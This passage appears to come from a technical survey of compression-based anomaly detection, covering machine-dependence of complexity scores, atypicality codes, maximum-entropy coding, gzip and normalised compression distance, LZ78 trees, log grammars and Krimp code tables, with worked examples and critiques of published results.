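|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 72 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 272 | 12 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1,056 | 11 | 0.80 |

The coefficients show real agreement on the shortest strings. The value of 0.80 at 12 bits is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparison covers about 1% of the possible groups and leaves out most strings of that length, including nearly all that look random. The paper calls the coefficient of 0.44 at 6 bits highly significant, but by the usual approximation, chance alone would produce a value at least that high among 15 items about one time in twenty.

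Two systems can also rank strings identically and still assign them different complexities in bits. For strings of three bits, the Turing machines' most common output had a frequency of 0.436 and their least common 0.003, which, after taking logarithms, is a difference in complexity of 7.2 bits. For the cellular automata, the frequencies were 0.016 and 0.002, a difference of 3 bits. A detector with a threshold in bits could therefore give different verdicts in the two systems even if they ranked every string identically.

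From these results, Delahaye and Zenil conjecture that the frequencies from each kind of machine converge as the experiments grow, and that both kinds converge to the same limit. They would call a model of computation natural if it ranks all but the rarest strings in the same order as that limit. They offer this definition without proving either conjecture.

Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, use the same idea to estimate the complexity of strings too short for ordinary compressors. They compute the output frequencies once and store them. They then split a longer object into blocks, look up a small program for each and combine the results. The method can detect rules that statistical compressors miss, but where it loses accuracy it behaves like an ordinary entropy measure. They leave open whether some machine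 is natural in the sense of converging faster than all others.

### Agreement among formalisms that people chose

The agreement between Turing machines and cellular automata may partly reflect human taste. They are not a random sample of universal and near-universal systems, since people study them because their rules are few, local and easy to write down. Agreement among many different formalisms invented independently might point to something beyond their inventors' taste. Both experiments also began with a nearly uniform background, which favours uniform outputs, and used each background together with its opposite, which favours symmetry between zeros and ones. Some of the agreement may therefore come from this shared design.

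The definition by majority has a related weakness, because somebody must first choose which formalisms to compare, just as Müller had to choose a class of computers. Under this definition, a header machine counts as unnatural because its ranking differs from that of the other machines in the comparison. If most of those machines hid strings of zeros, an ordinary Turing machine would count as unnatural too.

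Human preferences also don't match the patterns that universal machines can find, so Romano and colleagues made their language too weak to generate π. Programmers who want to solve interesting problems usually prefer a richer language, and *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) observes that they tend to choose its details with very loose justification. Bauwens and colleagues suggest that large language models could now supply the probabilities, since their training data contain so much human experience, but add that people would then have to agree on the model and its training data. They see no practical hope of basing a formal standard of statistical proof for use in court on any specific complexity function.

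Agreement among formalisms is a useful check on robustness. If a laboratory might reasonably have used any of five languages, and all five flag a record, its choice among them did not determine the result. Confirmed cases would be stronger evidence that one machine is better than another. Suppose engineers later learn which sensor records came from real faults, and one machine detects more of them than a second does at the same false-alarm rate. That is a good reason to use the first machine for this sensor, though it may do worse on medical images.

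*Realism about the external world* (2026) avoids the search by accepting as predictions only statements that hold for every universal machine. This follows the usual practice in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, where theorems do not depend on the choice of machine. For example, after a long enough run of ones, the universal prior of any machine gives a probability close to 1 that the next bit is also a one. The restriction works for statements about limits like this one, but applied to a single record, it would stop a detector from ever raising an alarm, because every record scores below the threshold on some universal machine.

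## Atypicality: comparing the typical code with a universal code

A detector needs no reference machine if its score does not involve shortest programs. Randomness deficiency keeps its false-alarm bound when a computable code replaces the shortest program, and Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, develop a detector of this kind. They call a sequence atypical if it takes fewer bits to describe by itself than in the best code for typical data:

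L_a(x) < L_t(x)

Here L_t(x) is the length of x in the typical model's ideal code, and L_a(x) is its length in a universal code. "Universal" has a weaker meaning than in "universal machine". A universal code is a single computable code that compresses data from any source in a stated class nearly as well as the best code for that source. For example, a universal code for the class of all biased coins compresses the tosses of any such coin almost as well as a code designed for that coin's bias.

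Høst-Madsen and colleagues take the idea from the theory of algorithmic randomness but reject Kolmogorov complexity for the calculation. No program can compute it, and it is defined only up to a constant, so it would not be comparable with L_t, which an analyst knows to within a few bits.

Many earlier detectors compared compressed sizes, for example by checking whether new data needed as many bits per symbol as the training data. This can fail. Suppose the typical coin gives a one with probability 1/3, and someone replaces it with a coin that gives a one with probability 2/3. The best code for either coin uses 0.918 bits per toss, so the compressed sizes match. Atypicality detects the change because L_t is the length of the new tosses in the old coin's code. In that code a one takes 1.585 bits and a zero 0.585, so a sequence with two thirds ones takes 1.252 bits per toss. That is a third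 of a bit per toss more than the best code uses, or 33 bits after 100 tosses.

### What a description must include

Høst-Madsen and colleagues require what they call strict decodability, which means that a receiver must be able to reconstruct the sequence from the bits alone. The bits therefore have to encode that the universal code is in use, where the sequence ends, and, if there are several universal codes, which one applies. These extra bits matter even though a detector never transmits anything, because without them the detector could choose a code to fit each sequence after seeing it, and every sequence has some code that fits it.

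Take a typical coin with probability p of a one, and a sequence of l tosses in which a share p̂ are ones. The typical code needs

L_t = l [p̂ log2(1/p) + (1 - p̂) log2(1/(1 - p))]

The universal code describes the sequence by its number of ones and its position in a list, as in the earlier example of biased bits. This takes about l H(p̂) + ½ log2 l bits, where H(p̂) is the number of bits per toss in the ideal code for a coin with bias p̂. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen interpreted the second term as the bits needed to describe the unknown parameter. Since l tosses determine the coin's bias only to within about 1/√l, the code only needs to choose among roughly √l values, which takes ½ log2 l bits.

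The header that announces the universal code takes -log2 δ bits if a fraction δ of sequences is atypical. The length l needs a code of its own, because nobody knows in advance how long atypical sequences are. Rissanen's code for integers uses a constant plus

log2* l = log2 l + log2 log2 l + log2 log2 log2 l + ...

where the sum stops at the last positive term. Writing l in binary takes about log2 l bits, but the receiver must also know how many digits to read, then how many digits that number has, and so on. For l = 1,000, the terms are 9.97, 3.32, 1.73 and 0.79, a total of 15.8 bits.

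Høst-Madsen and colleagues keep only the first of these terms and combine the header with the constant into a single number τ. Subtracting l H(p̂) from L_t leaves l times the relative entropy between p̂ and p, which is

D(p̂||p) = p̂ log2(p̂/p) + (1 - p̂) log2((1 - p̂)/(1 - p))

The universal code is therefore shorter when

D(p̂||p) > (τ + 1.5 log2 l)/l

For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and τ = 10, the right-hand side is about 0.025 bits per toss. When p̂ is near 1/2, the relative entropy is about 2(p̂ - 1/2)²/ln 2, so the criterion flags sequences whose share of ones falls outside roughly 0.407 to 0.593. These limits depend on which overhead bits the detector counts.

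| Charges for 1,000 tosses | Bits the universal code must save | Shares of ones it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Header only | 10.0 | below 0.441 or above 0.559 |
| Header and frequency of ones | 15.0 | below 0.428 or above 0.572 |
| Header, frequency and first term of the length | 24.9 | below 0.407 or above 0.593 |
| Header, frequency and all terms of the length | 30.8 | below 0.397 or above 0.603 |

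### False alarms

For a fair coin, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the share of ones is at least d away from 1/2 to 2e^(-2ld²). At the edge of the flagged region, 2ld² equals (τ + 1.5 log2 l) ln 2, so the probability P_A(l) that the criterion flags l ordinary tosses satisfies

P_A(l) ≤ 2^(1-τ) l^(-3/2)

In the example, this bound is about one in 16 million. The true probability is roughly one in 200 million, and the Kraft inequality alone would guarantee only that it is at most about one in a million. For other values of p, the first bound is multiplied by a factor that tends to 1 as l grows.

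An ordinary statistical test also compares l D(p̂||p) with a threshold, but it doesn't determine how the threshold should change with l. If the threshold stays fixed, the false-alarm rate does not fall as sequences get longer. The coding argument gives a rule for changing the threshold, which is statistically equivalent to using Rissanen's integer code as a prior over lengths and adding a penalty for the unknown frequency.

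Høst-Madsen and colleagues prefer not to call these cases false alarms. They call a sequence intrinsically atypical if the typical model produced it by chance, and extrinsically atypical if something else produced it. A casino would want to investigate a long winning streak in either case.

The criterion is most useful when an unusual stretch could begin and end anywhere in a long stream, because it can compare a short stretch that deviates a lot with a long one that deviates a little. But in a stream of fair coin tosses, every toss belongs to infinitely many stretches, so one of them might look atypical by chance. Høst-Madsen and colleagues bound the probability that a given toss lies in any atypical stretch by 2^(-τ) times a factor that grows like √τ. The result is relevant beyond coins because the ideal code turns data from any typical model into bits that resemble fair tosses.

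They also claim that if the bits encoding a stretch's length were not counted, leaving a threshold of τ + ½ log2 l, every toss would lie in an atypical stretch with probability 1. Their proof has a gap. At each length, it needs the probability of crossing the threshold given that no shorter stretch has crossed it, but it uses the unconditional probability, which can be much larger. The claim itself is false when τ is large. Grouping the stretches by length into successive doublings and applying a standard bound on the maximum of a random walk shows that a toss lies in an atypical stretch with probability below 0.6 for τ = 30, and that this probability tends to zero as τ increases. Their simulation suggests a transition near ½ log2 l, but they acknowledge that convergence is hard to test numerically.

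A weaker version of the claim is true. If the threshold does not grow with length, every toss lies in an atypical stretch, because a random walk eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard deviations. The threshold must therefore grow with length, but the factor of 1.5 comes from the particular code.

### Richer classes of sources

The sequence 010101... contains equal numbers of zeros and ones, so a code for biased coins does not flag it as atypical. Høst-Madsen and colleagues therefore extend the class to finite-state machines, whose next symbol depends on which of a limited number of states they are in. A universal code can list these machines in a fixed order and use log2* j bits, plus a constant, to specify the j-th. If the number of states has a fixed limit, the false-alarm rate for a fair coin still falls like l^(-3/2). A machine with more states has more chances to fit random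 data, but its extra parameters also take more bits to encode. The matching result for stretches within a stream is only a conjecture.

Trying every machine would take too long, so in practice they use context tree weighting. This method predicts each bit from the few bits before it and averages over different context lengths. They prefer it to the better-known Lempel-Ziv method because Lempel-Ziv's excess length per symbol shrinks only like 1/log l, which is too slow for short sequences.

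The typical model is often also unknown, so the typical code has to learn it from training data. The code must stop learning after training, or it will adapt to the anomaly. In one simulation, Høst-Madsen and colleagues trained a code on data that mostly repeated 101 and tested it on data that mostly repeated 100. When the code kept learning during the test, it soon picked up the new pattern, and the difference between L_t and L_a nearly vanished. The difference stayed large when they froze the code's probabilities after training.

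### Tests on real data

The first experiments used 40,000 real coin tosses by two Berkeley students, who got 20,217 heads. That is 2.17 standard deviations above the expected 20,000, but a code fitted to this frequency saves only 3.4 bits, and it would have to save more than 33 bits at τ = 10 for the tosses to count as atypical. Høst-Madsen and colleagues inserted other binary data into these tosses. One insertion recorded whether each word in a book was longer than the one before, and another came from RANDU, a once widely used random number generator with known defects. Both insertions stood out as atypical. So did a record of whether the heart sped up or slowed down from one beat to the next, by a margin the researchers could not explain.

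In a second group of tests, the researchers trained the typical code on human DNA and inserted fragments from the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* or from HIV into about 20,000 bases of other human DNA. The insertions were originally about 2,000 bases long, but the software could only handle atypical stretches of a few hundred, so they removed the middle of each. The detector found both kinds of fragment. In a third test, a code trained on normal heart rhythms located a stretch of abnormal rhythm in another recording.

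These experiments show that the method can find structure that nobody specified in advance. Each result is a plotted example, with no detection rates, false-alarm counts or comparisons with other detectors, so we can't tell from them how reliable the method is.

A test on whale calls came closer to real use. Sabeti and Høst-Madsen (2017), in a companion paper also titled *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, used recordings from an underwater microphone near Oahu, Hawaii. A human operator had marked the calls on six randomly chosen days between March 2007 and September 2008. The typical code modelled ocean noise by predicting each sample from the previous ten. They refitted it every five minutes to allow for changes in the weather. Refitting works only because the calls are too short to affect the fit much. Sabeti and Høst-Madsen plot precision (the share of detections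 that were correct) against recall (the share of calls found) for their method and an established detector, but give no single figure comparing the two.

Sabeti, Song and Hero (2021), in *Data Discovery Using Lossless Compression-Based Sparse Representation*, looked for signs of infection in temperature readings from wearable devices. Volunteers wore the devices for three days before and five days after exposure to a common-cold virus. For the typical code, they used descriptions learned from the first two days. For the universal code, they searched for the shortest new description of each stretch of 256 readings, about 43 minutes. In the infected volunteer whose results they plot, every flagged stretch came after exposure. They found no anomalies in volunteers who did not shed the virus.

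Sabeti, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *A Pattern Dictionary Method for Anomaly Detection*, keep the same comparison but build the typical code from a dictionary of patterns in the training sequence.

### Measurements on a continuous scale

An exact real number would take infinitely many bits to encode, so Sabeti and Høst-Madsen round every reading to r binary places. This adds r bits per reading to both code lengths. Those bits cancel when one length is subtracted from the other, leaving the logarithm of a density ratio, so a change of units has no effect if it applies to both codes. If it applies to only one, the lengths are no longer comparable. Multiplying the readings by 1,000, for example, would shift the difference by about 10 bits per reading.

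The usual estimate for encoding k unknown parameters is (k/2) log2 l bits, which matches the length of actual codes only up to a constant. Sabeti and Høst-Madsen warn that this constant has a critical effect on detection and false alarms. This is a small version of the problem with Kolmogorov complexity, but here they can avoid it by computing the length of an actual code. Their code predicts each reading from those before it.

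Early predictions are unreliable because they rest on few readings, so the code widens them. Suppose the readings have a known variance σ² and an unknown mean. After n readings, the code predicts the next one with a bell curve centred on their average, with variance σ² + σ²/n. No readings come before the first, so someone must choose a default distribution for it. A bell curve ten times as wide adds 3.3 bits to the code length of a reading at its centre.

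### Maximum-entropy codes

A newer method judges whether a whole batch of readings comes from the typical model. Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding*, start with a list of statistics, such as the mean and variance. For each statistic, they find the distribution with the greatest entropy, roughly the most spread-out one, among those that match the batch's average value. The code based on this distribution has the smallest worst-case average length over all sources that match this average, so it builds in as little as possible beyond the statistic.

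The total code length includes log2* i bits to specify the i-th statistic on the list and further bits to specify its value. The detector sums the weights 2^(-length) of all the codes rather than using only the shortest one, much as the universal prior sums the weights of programs.

Detailed statistics can reveal more kinds of departure from the typical model, but they are less sensitive to small ones. For a statistic with k components and a batch of M readings, the smallest detectable relative entropy falls as 1/M and grows almost in proportion to k. Abolfazli and colleagues therefore combine simple and detailed statistics and penalize the detailed ones more heavily.

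They show with histograms that adding the weights of all the codes can work better than choosing the shortest code. Suppose typical readings are uniform between 0 and 1, and there is a histogram with m equal bins for every m. Two identical readings share a bin however narrow the bins are, which saves about log2 m bits. Specifying m takes log2* m bits, slightly more than the saving, so narrowing the bins does not guarantee a code short enough to trigger a flag. But the combined weight of all the histograms is infinite, so a detector that adds the weights flags any batch with a repeated reading.

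This is correct for ideal real numbers, since a continuous source never repeats a value. But real instruments round their readings. If the readings have two decimal places, a batch of 13 ordinary readings is more likely than not to contain a repeat, so a practical detector would have to stop refining the bins at the instrument's precision.

In simulations, the researchers compared the method with a multidimensional version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative distributions of two samples. They used six pairs of typical and anomalous sources, all Gaussian or close to it, and ran 500 trials with each source. Their method did better for all six pairs. For real data, they first used a neural network to convert the typical data into an approximately Gaussian form. They report that the method outperformed other methods based on such networks in most cases, though its results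 then depend on the network as well as the statistics.

### The choices that replace the machine

The class of sources has the largest effect on the score. For 1,000 bits of 010101..., a code for biased coins saves nothing, while a context-tree code saves more than 900 bits, and the gap grows as the sequence continues. The difference between two universal codes therefore has no fixed limit, unlike the difference between two universal machines, which is bounded by a constant. As far as anyone can tell, none of the codes described here can compress the binary digits of π any better than fair coin tosses, however long the record.

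A choice of statistics can also make a detector less sensitive to a change without hiding the change completely. Abolfazli and colleagues consider typical data that follow a chi-squared distribution, which is lopsided. If the statistics are the mean and variance, the corresponding code uses a symmetrical bell curve, which fits even typical data badly. The data must therefore change a lot before this code becomes shorter than the typical code. The averages of x and ln x work better because they lead to a family of distributions that includes the chi-squared.

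The code for integers matters less. In the table of charges, including all of that code's terms raises the upper limit for 1,000 tosses from 593 ones to 603. The code for parameters can matter more, and Sabeti, Song and Hero list two versions of it. Both have a term of ½ log2 l per parameter, but one adds a flat 2.5 bits and the other adds log2* of the parameter's whole-number part. In the second version, the added term is 0 bits for a parameter of 1 metre but 15.8 bits for the same parameter written as 1,000 millimetres, so the score again depends on the choice of units.

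The choice of penalty for parameters affected their analysis of temperature data. With their own penalty, the number of components in the best description varied about 1.7 times as much after exposure as before in two infected volunteers, and 0.93 and 1.17 times as much in two others. With two other standard penalties, the ratios for the infected volunteers fell to between 0.79 and 1.15, which no longer set them apart from the other two.

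The last choice is τ, which was originally the number of bits needed to announce an atypical sequence. Ignoring the constant, a value of 10 means expecting about one sequence in 1,000 to be atypical. Sabeti, Song and Hero suggest tuning τ by cross-validation, which requires examples with known answers. Høst-Madsen and colleagues note that an analyst can do without τ by ranking the stretches and examining the most atypical first.

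They regard atypicality as a property of the data, so in the ideal case no anomalies are missed, because an anomaly that no code can exploit has left no trace in the data. This argument applies to the set of all possible codes. If a particular universal code fails to compress the data, the pattern may just lie outside the class that code covers.

For short records, stated choices are still better than an unspecified constant. In the coin example, the extra bits total 25 and anyone can recompute them, whereas interpreters for everyday programming languages may take 10,000 bits or more. Two laboratories that prefer different universal codes can also combine them by adding one bit to indicate which code follows. The combined score is never more than one bit below the higher of the two, and the false-alarm bound from the Kraft inequality still holds.

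A list of codes will never reveal some regularities, whereas a universal machine would eventually reveal any computable pattern. The laboratories also have to fix their list before they look at the record, just as they would have to fix a reference machine, because strict decodability counts the bits needed to select a code from the list but not the bits needed to describe the list itself.

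## File compressors and learned code tables as novelty detectors

Many published detectors replace the shortest program with a file compressor such as gzip, a lossless code already installed on most computers. The analyst compresses some normal data, compresses it again with a new item added, and uses the increase in compressed size as the item's novelty score. This needs only a few lines of code and no statistical model. The choice of compressor matters just as the choice of reference machine did, but no invariance theorem limits how far two compressors can disagree.

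### Repeats within a window

gzip uses a method that Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published in 1977, known as LZ77. It reads the data from left to right and looks for stretches of three or more bytes that have occurred before. It replaces each one with a pointer, which states how far back the earlier copy starts and how many bytes to copy. For example, 1234123512341235 becomes

1, 2, 3, 4, (back 4, copy 3), 5, (back 8, copy 8)

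A second stage gives the shortest codewords to the characters and pointers that occur most often.

gzip can therefore exploit exact repeats and unequal frequencies, but few other regularities. Suppose someone takes 1,000 patternless bytes and adds one to each. A very short program can turn the first string into the second, but gzip finds almost nothing to copy and stores the second string nearly in full.

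The pointers in gzip reach back at most 32,768 bytes, so in a log with 100 bytes per line, gzip can compare a new line with only the last 330 or so. In a busy log, a routine message that appears once a week will look new every time, however many months of normal data the analyst supplies.

### The growth of a compressed file

If C(x) is the size of x after compression, the usual score is

C(normal data followed by x) - C(normal data)

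This estimates -log2 P(x), the first term of the randomness deficiency, using the normal data in place of the typical model. A high score means a long code. *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression* (Wang, Han and Fang, 2011) illustrates it by joining four normal log sequences, 1234, 1235, 1234 and 1235, and compressing the result with gzip.

| New sequence | Compressed size with the normal data | Growth |
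|---|---|---|
| None | 30 bytes | – |
| 1234 | 30 bytes | 0 bytes |
| 1237 | 31 bytes | 1 byte |
| 32145 | 35 bytes | 5 bytes |

These numbers depend on how much of the added text a pointer can copy. Adding 1234 only makes the last pointer copy 12 characters instead of 8. For 1237, the pointer copies 11 characters and gzip stores the 7 separately, which takes one byte. Nothing in 32145 matches earlier text, so each of its five characters takes a byte.

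The 16 characters of normal data grow to 30 bytes because gzip adds a header and trailer of at least 18 bytes to every file. Subtracting the two sizes cancels this overhead. However, the sizes are whole bytes, so the score changes in steps of 8 bits, which is coarse for a detector whose threshold might be 20 bits.

Wang and colleagues reject gzip for real logs, partly because it finds repeats only within a limited window. It also works on single bytes, although the natural unit of a log is a whole entry. Joining sequences end to end also creates accidental patterns, such as 34123, which occurs twice in the joined normal data but not within any single sequence. They also apply the window objection to bzip2, mistakenly believing that it uses LZ77. It sorts the characters in each block by their context, and a block can hold up to 900,000 bytes.

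Window size alone can reverse a ranking. Let item A be 1,000 patternless bytes that last appeared 50,000 bytes back in the normal data, and let item B be 500 patternless bytes that have never appeared. A's earlier copy is outside gzip's window, so gzip needs about 1,000 extra bytes for A and 500 for B, and A scores as more novel. The compressor xz, with a default window of 8 megabytes, can encode A with a few pointers, which makes B the higher-scoring item.

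### Distances between files

Another family of scores measures how different two objects are. The information distance between x and y is the larger of K_U(x|y) and K_U(y|x). Up to a small error, this is the length of the shortest program that can turn x into y and also y into x. Large objects can be far apart in bits and still have most of their content in common, so the normalised information distance divides by the larger complexity:

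max{K_U(x|y), K_U(y|x)} / max{K_U(x), K_U(y)}

It is close to 0 when each object makes the other easy to describe, and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. The choice of machine barely affects it for large objects, because the invariance constant is small compared with the objects' complexities.

Cilibrasi and Vitányi, in *Clustering by Compression*, replace K with the output of a real compressor to get the normalised compression distance:

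NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) - min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Here xy is files x and y joined together. If x compresses to 1,000 bytes, y to 800 and the joined file to 1,200, the distance is (1,200 - 800)/1,000 = 0.4. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes the NCD as a family of distances, one for each compressor, and says that better compressors should give better results.

Cilibrasi and Vitányi prove that the NCD behaves like a proper distance, up to small errors, if the compressor is "normal". One condition is that two copies of a file compress to hardly more than one copy does. They also report that their clustering method is robust to the choice of compressor.

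gzip meets that condition only for files that fit in its window. Take 20,000 patternless bytes and join the file to itself. gzip encodes the second copy with about 80 pointers, so the distance from the file to itself is about 0.01. With 40,000 patternless bytes, the first copy is out of reach when the second begins. The joined file takes twice the space of one copy, and the distance from the file to itself is about 1, as if it had nothing in common with itself. With xz, the distance stays near 0.

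Very short strings have the opposite problem, because the fixed overhead does not cancel in a ratio. Two unrelated ten-character strings take about 30 bytes each in gzip and about 40 bytes together, so their distance is (40 - 30)/30 = 0.33, which makes them look closely related.

### Anomaly detection without parameters

Keogh, Lonardi and Ratanamahatana (2004), in *Towards Parameter-Free Data Mining*, argue that algorithms with many settings are easily tuned to work on one dataset and no others. They cite a paper that reports results for 64 settings of a new measure for comparing time series, 11 of them slightly better than an established method. The established method's only setting had not been tuned. When Keogh and his colleagues tuned it, the method beat all 64.

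Their own measure divides the compressed size of two joined files by the sum of their separate compressed sizes:

CDM(x,y) = C(xy) / (C(x) + C(y))

Unrelated files score near 1 and related files score lower. To find an anomaly in a time series, the algorithm compares each half with the whole series, keeps the less similar half, and repeats until it can't divide any further. This takes twelve lines of code. A variant cuts the series into windows and scores each one against the whole, which also indicates how strong an anomaly is.

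Keogh and colleagues compared the second version with four other detectors, each with three to six settings. For every experiment, they spent an hour of computer time and an hour of human time tuning each of the four. They counted their own method as successful only if it found the anomaly with the first window size they chose and with windows four times and one quarter that size.

In the first test, the compression method and a tuned support vector machine both found a disturbance in a noisy sine wave. A second test changed the wave's period by 5% in the test data and replaced half of one wave with its absolute value. The compression method found the altered half-wave, but the support vector machine and another rival method flagged other places more strongly.

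The method also found the anomaly in all 20 test series from the Aerospace Corporation. In a heart recording of 21,600 points, its two strongest detections matched abnormal beats that a cardiologist had marked, while the rival methods gave wrong answers. In a video of an actor repeatedly drawing a replica gun, it found the moment she missed the holster and started laughing.

These tests show that the method can find very different kinds of anomaly, but they provide little evidence about false alarms. Each Aerospace series contained an inserted anomaly, and the halving algorithm always returns a location, even for a series without an anomaly. The Kraft inequality doesn't provide a false-alarm bound either, because the score is a ratio with no typical model in it.

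The method also has settings, though they are less visible. Keogh and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the compressor and gzip's window, but argue that this leaves no real choice because one should use whatever compresses the data best. For primate DNA, they needed a specialised compressor and expected gzip to give less meaningful distances.

Their own example of three heart recordings shows a difficulty with this rule. The files list every reading to 14 decimal places, but two of the instruments recorded only about half as many digits, so their readings end in zeros. Those two files compress well together because of the zeros, although one of them belongs with the third file by the shape of its heartbeats. A compressor that exploits the zeros saves a lot of space without helping to compare the hearts. Keogh and colleagues solve this by converting each series into letters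 from a small alphabet before compressing it. They say that the anomalies in their tests also show up in the original files, but that the conversion makes the method work on much smaller datasets.

Formatting can also help a compressor detect anomalies. In one Aerospace series, the anomaly was a gap in the data, which the software wrote as the letters "NaN". The rival programs crashed, but the compression method detected the unfamiliar letters.

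### A tree of probabilities

In *Anomaly Detection for Individual Sequences with Applications in Identifying Malicious Tools*, Siboni and Cohen (2020) object that the total compressed size reduces everything about normal behaviour to one number. They use Lempel and Ziv's second method, LZ78, to build a model that assigns a probability to any short sequence.

LZ78 cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest stretch that is not yet on its list. It divides aabdbbacbbda into

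a | ab | d | b | ba | c | bb | da

The phrases form a tree that starts with four leaves, one for each letter. Every new phrase turns one leaf into a branch with four leaves, so after eight phrases the tree has 4 + 8 × 3 = 28 leaves, all equally probable. Ten of them lie under b, so b has probability 10/28 at the start of a phrase.

To score a new sequence, the detector follows its letters through the tree and multiplies the probabilities, returning to the root whenever it reaches a leaf. The sequence abba gets 7/28 × 4/7 × 1/4 × 7/28 = 1/112, or 6.8 bits. The sequence bdca gets 10/28 × 1/10 × 4/28 × 1/4 = 1/784, or 9.6 bits, so it is more novel. The tree has no window and does not change during testing, so repeating an anomaly cannot make it look normal.

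Siboni and Cohen first tested the method on botnets, groups of hijacked computers that receive orders through ordinary-looking web connections. They grouped 3.7 million transactions, recorded over about three hours, into 19,164 legitimate connections and 65 hostile ones. They used only the times between successive transactions, rounded to a few levels. With a single short sequence per connection, a threshold that caught every hostile connection also flagged 11.75% of the legitimate ones. A majority vote over several sequences of ten reduced this to 2.3%.

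They chose that threshold using the test labels, so the figure is optimistic. A threshold set from the training data alone gave 5.1%. Even a rate of 2.3% would mean about 445 false alarms over all the legitimate connections, nearly seven for each hostile connection. The number of rounding levels had little effect, and including some hostile traffic in the training data did not noticeably harm the results.

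The second dataset was the number of New York taxi passengers in each half hour, with five days known to be unusual: a marathon, three holidays and a blizzard. Siboni and Cohen rounded the counts to 20 levels and scored five hours at a time.

| Detector | Unusual days found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LZ78 tree, strict threshold | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| LZ78 tree, intermediate threshold | 5 of 5 | 4 |
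| LZ78 tree, loose threshold | 5 of 5 | 8 |
| Numenta, based on a recurrent neural network | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| Prelert, a commercial detector | 5 of 5 | 9 |

The tree is competitive here, but five events are too few to rank the detectors.

A third test shows that the result can depend on the distance measure as well as the code. To detect a program that was secretly copying files from a web server, Siboni and Cohen built a tree for each half-hour session and measured how far its probabilities were from those of normal traffic. They applied two measures to the same trees. By mean squared error, the two sessions with leaks scored 0.96 and 1.26, while the six normal sessions scored at most 0.43. By relative entropy, one leak scored 17.2 but the other only 2.05, below two of the normal sessions, which scored 2.12 and 4.12.

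The score also depended on the normal data. Under relative entropy, a leak scored 19.05 against ordinary browsing. After the researchers added legitimate downloads of 1.3 megabytes to the normal traffic, the leak scored 0.79, slightly less than a normal session.

### The order in which data become a string

A file compressor takes a one-dimensional string, so someone must decide how to write out an image or a table. Suppose a greyscale image is 40,000 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, with one byte per pixel. Its first row has no pattern, and the other 99 rows are exact copies of it. If the file lists the pixels row by row, each row starts 40,000 bytes after the previous one, which is outside gzip's window, and the compressed file is still about 4 megabytes. If it lists them column by column, each value occurs 100 times in succession, and the compressed file is about 80 kilobytes. An image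 half as wide would compress well in either order.

A universal machine can switch an image between row order and column order with a few instructions, however large the image, but with gzip the difference in compressed length between the two orders grows with every row. The theorem that a computable one-to-one recoding changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant therefore has no counterpart for gzip, and using gzip fully restores the dependence on representation that Kolmogorov complexity was meant to limit.

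### Grammars learned from logs

For real logs, Wang and colleagues build a grammar instead of using gzip. The grammar is a set of rules that generates the normal sequences. Whenever a pattern occurs twice, the algorithm names it and uses the name from then on. For 1234, 1235 and 1237, it creates the rule b = 123 and writes the sequences as b4, b5 and b7. The sequence 1239 then becomes b9 and adds two symbols to the grammar, while 2238 adds four. The grammar has no window, its units are whole log entries, and it ignores patterns that cross the boundary between two sequences.

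They tested this on a bug in the web server lighttpd that made a few requests time out. The log recorded every line of source code the server executed. The 500 correct requests produced 3.3 million log entries, which the grammar reduced to 2,793 symbols. Of 1,000 further requests, two timed out, and their sequences each added 41 symbols to the grammar. No other sequence added more than three.

A test on attacks against the screen-locking program xlock gave a less clear-cut result. Each list in the data recorded the requests that one process made to the operating system. Ten lists were normal and two came from attacks. The ranking depended on whether the score was the total number of added symbols or the number per entry.

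| Sequence | Symbols added | Symbols added per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, highest by total | 776 | 0.037 |
| Normal, highest per entry | 46 | 0.107 |
| First attack | 183 | 0.373 |
| Second attack | 176 | 0.381 |

The normal sequence with the highest total has about 21,000 entries, while each attack has fewer than 500. A long sequence has more opportunities to include something new, so this one ranks first by total. Dividing the total by length moves both attacks to the top, but it would also lower the score of a short attack hidden in a long sequence. Wang and colleagues report the top sequences by both measures.

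### Code tables for records

Many data tables consist of records whose fields have no natural order, such as the items in a shopping basket. *The Odd One Out*, by Smets and Vreeken, uses a code table for such data. The table lists sets of items that often occur together and gives each set a codeword. The method encodes a record by covering it with sets from the table and writing down their codewords. Sets that are used often get short codewords. The order of the items in a record does not affect its encoding.

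The Krimp algorithm follows the minimum description length principle, looking for the table that minimises the combined length of the table and the training data encoded with it. There are far too many possible tables to try them all, so Krimp considers candidate sets one at a time and keeps a set only if it saves more bits than it takes to list. The result can depend on the order of the candidates.

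Suppose the most useful set in the code table for an office building's entry log is {badge, main door, daytime}. Covering the training records takes 100 uses of the table's sets: 90 of this set, 4 of "main door" alone, and 2 each of "badge", "daytime" and "night" alone. The largest set therefore has a codeword of -log2 0.90 ≈ 0.15 bits, "main door" has one of 4.6 bits, and the other three have 5.6 bits each. An ordinary daytime entry takes 0.15 bits. The record {badge, main door, night} takes 15.9 bits because it needs three separate codewords, even though badges and the main door are both common.

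The table also shows the reason for the decision. Replacing "night" with "daytime" would reduce the score from 15.9 bits to 0.15. Smets and Vreeken emphasise that users of their method can see which changes to a record would change the decision. The size of a gzip file doesn't provide this information.

A single table becomes unwieldy when a record has several unrelated parts. If ten patterns of door use can each occur with any of ten patterns of computer use, the combined table may need 100 sets. CompreX, which Akoglu and colleagues introduced in 2012, divides the columns into related groups and learns a separate table for each, so 20 sets are enough. A record's score is the sum of its code lengths across the groups. Ebtekar and colleagues cite CompreX as an example of a method that looks for unusually long codes.

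A code table avoids the problems of windows and writing order, but it can only detect combinations of items. If a record contains exact amounts of money, someone must first divide the amounts into ranges, and a suspicious amount may fall in the same range as ordinary ones.

### Whether a better compressor would detect less

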